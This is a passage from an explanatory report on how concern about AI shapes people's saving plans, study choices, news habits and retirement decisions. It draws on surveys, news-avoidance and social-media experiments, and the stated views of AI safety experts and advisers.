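People who use AI more are less worried about it. In Anthropic's survey, 54 percent of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who never used it. Using AI may teach people to work with it or show them its limits, but people who like new technology may also be the first to adopt it. The Boston researchers, however, found that workers who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive were the least likely to fear for their jobs. Those who neither agreed nor disagreed were the most afraid. The researchers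 suggest that these workers were using AI for some tasks without getting much out of it. This would give the accounts clerk a reason to find out how much of the job AI can already do well, since people with only a vague impression seem to worry most.

### What worried workers expect to save

Economists would expect workers who fear losing their jobs to save more while they still earn a wage, which they call precautionary saving. The clerk's household was doing this when it cut its spending by £500 a month. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found the opposite among American workers who feared losing their jobs to AI.

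Chapleau and colleagues analyzed the answers of workers in a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads, surveyed in December 2024 and again in December 2025. In the first survey, 11 percent of these workers agreed that they expected to save a lower share of their earnings in the next year than in the current one, and 21 percent agreed in the second. Worried workers were more likely to agree in both surveys.

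Worried workers also differ from others in age and education, so a simple comparison could mislead. Chapleau and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of worry while holding other characteristics constant, including whether the person's saving rate had already fallen the year before. Worried workers were still about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less.

| Group | Compared with | More likely to expect to save less by |
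|---|---|---|
| All worried workers | All unworried workers | About 8 points |
| Unworried workers in 2025 | Unworried workers in 2024 | 10 points |
| Worried workers in either year | Unworried workers in 2024 | About 15 points |
| Worried workers over 45 | Younger unworried workers | 21 points |
| Unworried workers who could afford less than a year before (2025) | Unworried workers who could afford as much (2025) | 13 points |
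| Worried workers who could afford less (2025) | Unworried workers who could afford as much (2025) | Nearly twice as much, about 25 points |

The second and third rows imply that the gap between worried and unworried workers fell from about 15 points in 2024 to about 5 in 2025. The 2024 figure is based on very few people, because 5 percent of a panel of 1,300 is at most 65. By the end of 2025, expecting to save less had become common among people with no fear of AI.

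Chapleau and colleagues suggest that many worried workers were already short of money, or expected to be. Precautionary saving requires spare income, and someone who expects to be out of work by June will probably save less next year, however prudent they are. The answers about prices support this explanation. In 2025, 41 percent of workers said they could not have afforded the same goods and services they had bought in 2024. Of these, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of the rest. After the researchers accounted for this, the effect of worry about AI was slightly smaller and less certain, and the effect of being able to afford less was about twice as large as the effect of worry.

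Among worried workers, men were more likely than women to expect to save less. Worry affected older workers less if they had used AI at work, perhaps because they had more savings or thought they could find another job. It affected younger workers more if they had used AI at work, and this group expected to save less. Some of these groups were small, and the researchers advise caution about their results.

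The study is good evidence that fear of losing a job to AI does not reliably lead people to save more, but weaker evidence that it makes them save less. People whose employers are doing badly have reason to fear for their jobs and to expect less money left over, regardless of AI. Chapleau and colleagues also asked about planned saving, not actual saving. They defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who planned to move money from a savings account into shares might count as saving less. The result is about the share of workers who expected to save less, so other worried workers may have planned to save more.

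The worry in the study was about losing a job, so the study also doesn't show that anyone has stopped saving because they expect a catastrophe or abundance. If the worried workers are right about their jobs, many of them are about to do the opposite of the recommendation in the savings table for a wage collapse, though some may have no choice.

### Degrees, searches and children

Students have already changed what they study. Computer science enrolment at American colleges was lower in autumn 2026 than a year before. The total includes students in every year of a degree, so the percentage fall must have been larger among new entrants, unless many existing students also left.

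Enrolment records are stronger evidence of how people behave than polls about their plans, but weaker evidence of why. Press reports link the fall to AI and to the loss of entry-level programming jobs. This fits with the rising concern among young adults in Pew's surveys and with the five-country survey of June 2025, in which 60 percent of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. But students also respond to ordinary hiring slumps, and graduate programmes in computing rely on foreign students, whose numbers can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The enrolment figures also can't show whether the students who went elsewhere chose well. If many of them picked the same few subjects because those seemed safe from AI, they will compete with one another for jobs.

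Political action is harder to find. Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass public movement. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, even after well-publicised statements by leading researchers. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until late August 2025, when the news was full of young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A search takes only a few seconds, so these low figures suggest that the warnings had moved few people to act. The figures predate the warnings of September 2026, which reached a much wider public.

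There appears to be no study of whether beliefs about AI change people's plans to have children. Surveys of parents cover other topics, such as the fear that a child will form a friendship (52 percent in the five-country survey) or a romance (69 percent) with a chatbot. A couple hesitating to have children because of AI therefore cannot look up how many others have hesitated for the same reason, or how those people feel about it now.

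### Experiments with warnings

People who read a lot about AI risk also differ in other ways from those who do not, so polls cannot isolate the effect of the reading. In a survey experiment, researchers give different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Since only chance decides who reads what, any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the texts.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in all, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned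 about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. People remained much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

So warnings have an effect, and people can apparently take on a new worry about AI without giving up an old one. But the experiments measured people's answers shortly after they read a few headlines. Someone who follows AI closely may read hundreds over several months, which could have a larger effect if the worry accumulates, or a smaller one if the reader gets used to it.

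The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond differently when human-level AI is predicted to arrive sooner. They gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different arrival dates, some only a few years away. Even those given the early dates did not greatly revise their expectations about automation or demand new policies. They may have been complacent, or they may have reasonably given little weight to a single forecast, since forecasters often revise their dates.

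On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 warnings, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions and saw each warning about three times. Every question showed four warnings, picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. A warning that people chose as most and least compelling equally often would score zero.

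Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which did well however they were worded. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and extinction. Extinction ranked last of the six themes overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

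The ranking is less informative than it looks. Respondents had to reject a message in every set of four, so a message can finish last and still persuade many of the people who read it. Each theme also had only three messages, so one poorly chosen message could greatly change the theme's score. Most of the poor result for mental health came from one message about an AI therapist that left the speaker doubting reality, and without it the theme would have scored zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because they want to mobilise the public and argue that everyday concerns are the way to do it.

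The test measured what people thought would motivate them, without requiring them to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore come first in the test and still lead more people to enrol in evening courses than to write to politicians.

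Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages failed because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage least with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. These tendencies are well established in psychology, but the message test did not measure whether any of them contributed to the failure. The result is compatible with that of Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can raise someone's concern about catastrophe without giving them anything they feel able to do about it. The voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely but ranked it below other issues may also feel there is nothing they can do.

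People's support for action against a catastrophe may depend as much on what they think would cause it as on whether they expect it. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues asked Americans how near they thought the end of the world was, whether humans or God would cause it, and how much control they had over it. People who thought humans would cause it tended to see larger risks and to support stronger action against them. Belief that God would cause it was not associated with the same support. This is a correlation, and people who already favour action may come to describe the danger as man-made. If the belief has some influence, however, a warning that presents an AI catastrophe as fate could discourage action even when it frightens people.

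## Experiments on following the news and giving it up

People who find the news frightening or useless can avoid it, and a growing number do. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, an annual survey covering dozens of countries, 42 percent said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. In Ireland the figure rose by ten points to 44 percent in the year to 2024, according to Tobitt (2024) in *News avoidance at record levels as four in ten ‘worn out’*. These figures include many people who have only cut down on news.

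The most common reason people give for avoiding the news is its effect on their mood. According to *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026), 39 percent of avoiders in the institute's 2025 report gave this reason, while 31 percent cited the amount of news, 30 percent the coverage of war and 29 percent the coverage of politics. Among British people who often or always avoided the news during the Covid pandemic, two-thirds cited their mood, a third said there was too much news, and 28 percent felt they could do nothing with the information. These are people's own explanations, and they could be wrong about how the news affects them.

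### Avoiding Covid news and feeling better

*News Avoidance during the Covid-19 Crisis* reports the most direct survey evidence that avoiding the news makes people feel better. Researchers surveyed 1,742 Dutch adults in April 2020 and three more times by early July, when 1,084 were still taking part. They compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so a naturally cheerful temperament could not explain the results. People who increased their news avoidance felt slightly better at the next survey.

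The improvement was tiny. A one-point rise on the seven-point avoidance scale went with a rise of 0.02 points on the seven-point well-being scale, so even moving from one end of the avoidance scale to the other would add only 0.12 points. The easing of the pandemic may account for some of the link, since infections fell over those months while avoidance and well-being both rose. The well-being questions also covered the previous four weeks, longer than the gap between some of the surveys, so part of the "later" well-being may have come before the avoidance.

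Results from a second Dutch panel point partly the other way. People upset by Covid news later avoided it more, but avoiding it did not change how the news made them feel. In a diary study, *The Mental Health Impact of Daily News Exposure During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, people who followed more Covid news worried more about the pandemic but were also more optimistic about it the same day. The worry was associated with more hopelessness, and the optimism with less general worry the next day.

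### A few minutes of bad news

To test whether news causes low mood, researchers have to choose at random who sees it. In *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Buchanan, Aknin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 people to spend at least two minutes reading a live Twitter feed of Covid news, to read a feed about acts of kindness during the pandemic, or to read nothing. On a five-point scale of positive feelings, the news readers averaged 2.38 and those who read nothing averaged 2.74. The gap was almost the same in a second experiment, in which 603 people watched either a YouTube video of about four minutes or nothing.

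The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group down to about the 34th percentile. That is a large drop for a few minutes of exposure. But the news did not clearly increase negative feelings such as sadness, and it reduced optimism only in the video experiment. Stories of kindness did no harm, which suggests that the harm came from the bad news rather than the scrolling.

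Buchanan and colleagues measured mood straight after the reading, so they could not tell how long the dip lasted. They suggest that repeated small dips could add up to something serious. That would follow if people did not recover between dips, but testing this requires a longer experiment.

### A week without news

Two longer experiments tested the effect of changing how much news people follow in ordinary life. In a "news vacation" experiment with 803 people in the United States, researchers paid 457 of them to avoid news on every device for a week and to talk as little as possible about current events, and gave the rest no instructions. In an experiment with 939 people in Poland, about half agreed instead to follow more news than usual for two weeks.

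Neither giving up the news nor following more of it had a detectable effect on well-being. The researchers had expected news to make people feel worse, and the samples were large enough to reveal a small effect, but people who gave up the news were no less anxious or angry and did not drink less. They also knew no less about current events at the end of the week, and the Poles who followed more news knew no more. Americans who gave up the news thought their society was slightly less divided, and Poles who followed more of it felt slightly warmer towards the opposing party, but neither result was very robust.

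One reason may be that people changed their habits less than they were asked to. The researchers tracked participants' web browsing and found that the Americans asked to avoid the news still visited news sites 3.9 times a day, compared with 5.2 for the others. The Poles asked to binge on news made 5.5 visits a day instead of 4.6. But the software did not record television or phone use, and the American avoiders reported cutting down much more than their browsing showed.

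Another reason is that most people follow little news to begin with. In the month before the experiments, only about 3% of the web pages participants visited were on news sites. Giving up such a small habit for a week cannot change much. The results did not differ for people who followed more news, but few of them can have followed it as closely as someone who reads about AI for two hours every evening. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a week without news is unlikely to lift an ordinary person's mood, but weaker evidence about people who follow the news closely.

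### Five weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment in which people gave up a whole app. The researchers recruited Americans who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27 percent to stay off the app for six weeks, and paid the others $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so the comparison shows the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards both groups said how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index of mood.

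| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in mood, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of someone who began at the 50th percentile | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Improvement as a share of that from an average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |
| Daily time saved on the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Daily time saved on all phone apps together | 9 minutes | No clear saving |

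Averaged over both apps, the improvement is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 changing their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less secure, because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, and after they adjusted for this it no longer met the standard they had set in advance. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 standard deviations.

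The overall improvement is less encouraging for someone worried about AI, because happiness improved most and anxiety least. The effect on anxiety alone was too small to distinguish from zero for either app. Seeing less news is also unlikely to explain much of the improvement. Politics made up only about 6 percent of what people saw on Facebook in 2020, and politically active users did not benefit significantly more than others. The apps also contain holiday photographs, arguments among relatives and advertisements, any of which might lower someone's mood.

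People who left also filled most of the time with other apps, including other social media. A person who deletes one app to escape AI news may well see the same news on another. Leaving all such apps at once might help more, but less than 1 percent of the people Allcott and colleagues invited completed the experiment, and those who did may have been unusually ready to leave.

Cutting down may work as well as stopping. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which people gave up their smartphones for a week, used them for an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Both changes reduced anxiety and depression, and four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut down. However, the participants reported their own phone use, which people estimate badly, and the experiment covered phone use in general rather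 than news specifically.

### What people lose by disengaging

Two of the same economists, Allcott and Gentzkow, ran an earlier experiment with two colleagues in 2018, which they describe in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (2025). The four recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid some to leave the platform for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Those who left were happier, less anxious and less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news. The American news vacation experiment showed no loss of knowledge, perhaps because a week is too short for one to appear.

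Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, tested the effect of following more news. They asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications switched on. Some, chosen at random, followed news organisations (or, in France, one news organisation and a popular news influencer). The others followed accounts about topics such as cooking, cinema and art.

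The news followers' scores on a current affairs quiz rose by 0.12 points more than the other group's, or one extra correct answer for every eight people. They had also heard of more true news stories, about one extra for every seven people. They became a little better at telling true stories from false ones because they believed more of the true ones. They were no better at rejecting the false ones. Trust in the news rose by 0.13 standard deviations, the largest of these effects.

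The gains were small, but participants followed only two news accounts, which are easily lost among the hundreds that many people follow. Only participants who switched on notifications clearly benefited. They may have been more interested in the news, but notifications also show headlines to people who never open the app to look for news. The news followers did not feel better informed, although they were. Altay and colleagues did not measure mood, so the experiment cannot show whether the knowledge came with any distress.

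PsyPost's *People who read Facebook article previews think they know more* describes an experiment in which people who read a full article answered the most questions about it correctly. Those who saw only previews in a Facebook feed did little better than people who had read nothing, but were more likely to overestimate what they knew. This overconfidence was greatest among people who are drawn to strong emotions. Someone who only skims headlines about superintelligence may therefore become more confident in their opinion without learning much.

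None of these quizzes measured whether the knowledge was useful. One question asked for the southernmost town in the Gaza Strip, which few people in France or Germany need to know to plan their lives. Decision theorists consider information valuable if it could change a choice. By that standard, a person can do badly on a news quiz and lose nothing, or do well and still not know something useful, such as that local employers have stopped hiring clerks.

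### Why headlines lean towards bad news

Readers' clicks encourage editors to choose gloomy headlines. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments that the website Upworthy had run on its visitors between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to different people at random to see which got the most clicks. Because the story was the same, the wording must have caused the difference in clicks. After removing unsuitable tests, the researchers were left with 12,448 tests, containing more than 53,000 headlines.

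On Upworthy, which had presented itself as a source of positive news, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 percent. On average, 139 of every 10,000 people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 people. An editor would hardly notice that in a single story, but a website that tests every headline and keeps those that get the most clicks will drift towards bad news without anybody intending it.

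Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, however, and found that they slightly reduced them. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and those associated with anger made no clear difference. The result for fear counts against the assumption that headlines about extinction are common because fear attracts readers. Earlier research found that fear and anger encourage people to share articles, which is public, unlike clicking. A frightening story about AI might therefore spread widely among people who would not have chosen to open it. Upworthy's headlines are also more than ten years old, and probably few were about AI, so they are better evidence of a general preference for bad news than of how people respond to any particular warning.

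A reader can allow for this bias without giving up the news. The amount of bad news in a feed depends partly on what other people click and share, so a week of gloomier headlines is weak evidence that the danger has grown.

### Whether AI news has the same effects

As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether AI news makes people anxious or whether reading less of it makes them calmer. The closest experiments measured opinions. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* measured how concerned people were about various harms after reading AI headlines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave people packets of news features and other texts to test whether describing AI as if it were a person changes their views of it. In either experiment, a person could become more concerned about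 a risk without becoming anxious.

Surveys do show a link between reading about AI and worrying about it. According to *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people who pay more attention to AI content see more danger of losing their jobs to AI or becoming dependent on it. The paper suggests that repeatedly seeing unpleasant stories about AI teaches people to associate it with unpleasant feelings. But people who already fear for their jobs also have more reason to read about AI, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

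The Covid experiments are the best substitute for experiments on AI news, because they too were about a danger that filled the news for months. The immediate dip in mood probably carries over, since a few minutes of discouraging material were enough to cause it. The effect over a year is harder to predict, and AI news differs from Covid news in ways that could make it better or worse.

Much AI news is about things that may never happen. In 2020, readers could watch the number of COVID-19 infections rise and then fall, and had some reason to relax when it fell. No such number shows that the danger from superintelligence has passed. Buchanan and colleagues pointed out that people often read about a threat to feel more in control of it, and that this may fail when reading cannot remove the uncertainty. Reading about AI for reassurance may fail for the same reason.

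AI news also has no obvious end. *The up-down-up pandemic news experience* found that young Dutch people were at first indifferent to news of the pandemic, then shocked into following it closely, then exhausted by it, before they settled into a new routine. The second Dutch panel fits this pattern, as almost 60 percent felt overloaded by Covid news in April 2020 and 49 percent did in June. People may get used to AI warnings in the same way, although each resignation or new model could start the cycle again. They may also start avoiding the news. *News Avoidance during the Covid-19 Crisis* attributes an 11-point rise in British news avoidance between 2017 and 2019 to Brexit, which was also a long story with few conclusions.

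Worry about a pandemic could prompt people to wash their hands or keep their distance, but a reader frightened by a story about extinction has nothing comparable to do. This might make AI news more distressing, but the evidence on powerlessness is mixed. In earlier research, interviews suggested that powerlessness was the main reason people avoid the news. In the second Dutch panel, feeling powerless did not predict later avoidance once the researchers accounted for people's other reactions, whereas feeling overloaded or emotionally charged did. News about jobs differs from news about extinction because a worker can respond by saving more or starting a course.

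If all news makes up about 3 percent of the pages most people visit, AI news must make up less, so giving it up will free little time and probably improve their mood very little. People who read about AI for hours have the most to gain, but no experiment has studied them.

### What therapists advise

Therapists see some of those people. Jenny and Justin Matthews, the anxiety specialists whom CBS News interviewed in September 2026, said their clients have anticipatory anxiety, or worry about something that has not happened yet. They suggest reading less and paying attention to the reason for reading. Justin Matthews advises people not to look something up when fear is driving them to do it, but sees no problem if they are curious about how AI works or how it could improve their lives. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, Jenny Matthews recommends an exercise that directs attention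 to the present, in which the person names five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste.

This is clinical opinion, and the therapists did not cite a trial of it with people worried about AI. It does not conflict with the news vacation experiment, which tested people who had joined a survey panel, whereas therapists treat people who are already suffering. The advice about motives also makes sense without a trial, since someone who searches for an answer out of fear is unlikely to settle a question that experts cannot.

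Their clients may not be typical of the people most at risk either. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review written for clinicians, cites a large study that found more AI anxiety among women, people over 60 and retired people. The reviewers suggest that older people feel less able to cope with new technology, and that young adults worry more about work. Advice to read less about AI may suit young adults better. A retired person who is anxious because AI is unfamiliar might benefit more from spending an afternoon trying it with a grandchild.

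Jenny Matthews advised people to put their energy into what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". For someone whose job is at risk, that information may be a redundancy notice, which may come too late to act on. They can still focus on what they can control and act in time if they have already chosen signposts for when to change their plan.

### Four information diets

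The table below compares four information diets that cover most of the range of how closely a person might follow AI. "Tested" means that an experiment supports the entry, but all of these experiments were on other kinds of news or on social media. "Inferred" means that the entry is a judgment based on the evidence above. The hours are calculated from the daily or monthly time in the first column.

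| Diet | Hours a year | Mood | Accuracy | Chance of missing something that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant feed (an hour a day) | 365 | Lower just after bad news (tested); lasting effect unknown | Previews teach little and encourage overconfidence (tested) | Low for big events, higher for small useful ones (inferred) |
| Daily headlines (ten minutes a day) | 61 | Probably little lasting effect (inferred) | Slightly better than with no news (tested) | Low (inferred) |
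| Monthly check of chosen sources (an hour a month) | 12 | Probably little effect (inferred) | Good if the sources are good and the person reads whole articles (inferred) | Low for slow changes, high for sudden ones (inferred) |
| None | 0 | No clear gain after one week (tested) | Falls over time (inferred) | High, unless somebody else passes on the news (inferred) |

Following the constant feed is hard to justify as a way to plan one's life. It takes 353 more hours a year than the monthly check, or nearly nine working weeks, and most of what it adds is repetition. It can be worth the time for people who enjoy it or who work on AI. A forecaster or safety researcher, for example, may need to know about a company's release within a day.

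Reading daily headlines has the best experimental support for accuracy, because it most resembles what Altay and colleagues tested. But the participants learned general news, and ten minutes of headlines a day may include nothing about AI for days and then a lot about one resignation. Someone who follows the news this way will usually do better to open one article than to read twenty previews.

Someone who reads AI news once a month learns of an event about 15 days after it happens, on average. That delay is harmless to the accounts clerk, who needs to notice a fall in hiring some 18 months before the job disappears. It would have been a serious problem for a freelancer abroad who relied on the Anthropic models suspended on 12 June 2026 and read about AI only on the first of each month. The freelancer would have learned of the suspension 19 days later, long after the work had stopped. An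 alert from the supplier avoids this delay without requiring the reader to follow other AI news.

Reading the news late can also give people a more accurate picture. Someone who first read about Evan Hubinger's warning in October 2026 was more likely to find an article that also covered the follow-up post narrowing it. They would also have avoided several days of reports that added little to the first one.

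Giving up AI news for a while is reasonable, especially for someone it is making ill. Someone who gives it up permanently needs another person, such as a partner, colleague or union official, who knows which events would change their plans and will tell them when one happens, but a friend who shares every alarming story would bring back the constant stream of news. Voters would also have to catch up before an election.

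Nobody has tested these diets on people who follow AI closely, so a reader who does could try one on themselves. For eight weeks, they could alternate a week of their usual reading with a week of almost none, and score their mood each night. With 28 nights of each kind, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about half a standard deviation in their nightly scores. The benefit from leaving Facebook was far too small to show up in such a test, but a reader whom AI news is making miserable would probably see a difference.

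## Personal accounts and published advice

Some people who follow AI closely have already rearranged their lives because of it, and others have published advice on whether to do so. Like case reports in medicine, the personal accounts can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the person's decisions caused it.

These accounts also come from only a few people. Most are well off, and most work in or near the AI industry, so they can take financial risks that a clerk could not. People whose bets failed seldom write about it, so most of the accounts come from people who were right or who don't know yet.

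### Six experts and their pensions

The best-known case is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* reports that Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around". In an October 2026 interview, reported in Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'*, Soares said he had paid nothing into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, for about a decade, and he put the chance of human extinction within the next ten years at more than 50 percent.

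In November 2026, Business Insider compared Soares with five other AI safety experts. The table draws on two summaries of the Business Insider article, Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

| Expert | Chance of an AI catastrophe or extinction | By when | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9%, unless humanity changes course | Within a century | Saves as much as possible |
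| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% | Within his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | More than 50% | Within ten years | Stopped about a decade ago |
| David Krueger | More than 50% | Possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% | Within several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | No figure, but considers extinction possible | No date | Has changed nothing |

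The two most pessimistic experts both save, so the size of the estimate does not predict who saves. When they expect catastrophe may matter more. Yampolskiy's figure covers a century, and if the danger were spread evenly over it, someone 20 years from retirement would have about a 25 percent chance of reaching it. Soares and Krueger expect catastrophe much sooner. But six people are too few to establish a pattern.

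Yampolskiy gives a different reason for saving. He would rather not be poor if the 0.1 percent chance of survival comes true. Taken literally, this means saving is worthwhile only if a dollar would do more than a thousand times as much good later as it would now. A professor who has everything he needs might still choose to save on that basis, but a family behind on the rent could not.

Soares's decision also depends on what he expects to happen before the catastrophe. He told his interviewer that people would be at "full employment" until AI killed them. Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks AI might make it hard for him to earn a living, and saves more for that reason. If AI does take people's jobs first, Soares could need the money he didn't save, even if he is right about extinction.

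A person who stopped putting $500 a month into retirement savings ten years ago would now have about $78,000 less, assuming 5 percent interest, and would also have missed any employer contributions. This does not show that Soares chose badly, because he has not reached retirement age and may have put the money to good use.

### Earlier bets on the end

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recalls that RAND employees who planned for nuclear war skipped their pension contributions because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Mowshowitz thinks this may not have been crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. Still, anyone who skipped contributions and reached retirement had a smaller pension.

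Mowshowitz also mentions Cate Hall, who publicly admitted that she had been very wrong to act on her earlier conviction that the end was near, and a report of dozens of similar cases. He blames a social cascade, in which people drew their confidence from one another instead of from the evidence. Admissions like Hall's are rare, which makes them especially useful. They suggest that someone surrounded by worried colleagues should ask whether they would believe the same thing if they worked somewhere else.

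Other people test whether pessimists are sincere by asking whether they save for retirement. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes Paul Bloom, a psychologist who met a computer science professor at a festival. The professor gave AI a 99 percent chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years, but avoided Bloom's questions about whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. Continuing to save would be odd at 99 percent, but it could still make sense at 50 or 70 percent, because stopping became the best choice in the savings table only above 83 percent. Mowshowitz complains that people often miss this difference and treat anyone who thinks the world might end as if they were certain it would.

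### Advice to live normally and advice to prepare

Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that AI was very likely to destroy everything of value, but still advised readers to live a normal life. One reason is that a normal future could happen, and people who have not prepared for it will become more anxious as it approaches. Their families also depend on them to be ready. Someone who has given up a career or run up debts will find it harder to admit a mistake. Mowshowitz also argues that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty, and that even the most pessimistic forecasts leave enough years for the debts to come due.

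The claim about emptiness is one person's judgment, and Mowshowitz allows that people differ. He has followed his own advice. Three years later he was still planning for retirement, partly for his family's peace of mind.

*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) gives more active advice. It recommends building up substantial savings in case wages collapse, getting to know well-informed people who can help with decisions when events move fast, and bringing forward goals that may become harder to reach once AI takes off, such as a promotion or a move abroad. It also recommends long-term debt at a fixed interest rate, citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth, a safe place outside the cities, and a supportive community.

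Todd repeated most of this eight months later in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), which also covered which skills to learn and how to judge information. By October 2026 Todd had found that AI was advancing faster than he had predicted, but the general fall in wages had not happened. Someone who followed the advice on saving would have spent less for two years and would still have the money, whereas buying a house in the country would be harder to reverse.

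A third adviser, John-Clark Levin, has studied the path to superhuman AI since 2010 and expects AGI within a decade. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, he tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now. He reasons that if AI goes well, everyone will be richer and money saved now will add less to their lives later, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He concludes that people in their thirties or younger should usually prefer spending a dollar today to spending it after 2050, though without running up credit card debt.

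### Three rules for saving

Elon Musk reaches a similar conclusion from optimism alone. In a post on 29 October 2026, quoted in Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is 'Pointless'*, he wrote that "super-intelligent abundance" would make saving for the distant future pointless. Most other advisers recommend some saving but disagree about how much. Todd and Gleave say to save more. A column in The Straits Times, *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*, says to save as usual. The forum post on retirement discussed earlier says to save in proportion to the chance that AI does not transform the world first.

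A short formula shows where they part. Let q be the chance that AI transforms the world before the saver retires. Let m be how much good a saved dollar would do on average in a transformed world, compared with an ordinary one. The expected worth of the dollar, compared with its worth if the future were certain to be ordinary, is

(1 − q) + q × m.

| Rule | What it implies about m | Worth of a saved dollar when q is 50% |
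|---|---|---|
| Save in proportion | Close to 0 | 0.5 |
| Save as usual | About 1 | 1 |
| Save more | Above 1 (here, 2) | 1.5 |

Two people can therefore agree on when AI will transform the world and still follow different rules, because they disagree about what money will be worth afterwards. As in the savings table, money matters mainly if wages collapse. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, a person living on a fifth of their former income benefits five times as much from each extra dollar. Then m is five times the share of transformed futures in which wages collapse. It equals 1 when that share is 20 percent, so a person has reason to save more than usual if they think the share is higher, and less if they think it is lower. The formula gives the worth of the next dollar, not the amount to save, so a worth of 0.5 does not mean saving half as much.

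The Straits Times column defends ordinary saving under three scenarios. If AI resembles railways or electricity, the economy will grow without a sudden leap, as it did between 1850 and 1929, when growth averaged just under 2 percent, and people will still have to pay for their old age. If AI does far more and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years, and human carers may cost more. If AI disappoints, markets will fall and governments will have less to spend on pensions. The column considers extinction too unlikely to plan around. Its main omission is the possibility that most wages fall while the economy grows, which would strengthen the case for saving.

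Gulf News' *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* gives the example of a household that gains from AI as a consumer but loses more in wages. AI cuts its bills by 100 dirhams a month, but the worker gets fewer shifts and takes home 400 dirhams less, leaving the household 300 dirhams a month worse off. The article also raises the question of which country would pay Musk's proposed "universal high income" to someone who works in the United Arab Emirates and retires elsewhere. Todd's advice on citizenship addresses the same problem. Savings matter more to people who cannot count on a share of any government's AI revenue.

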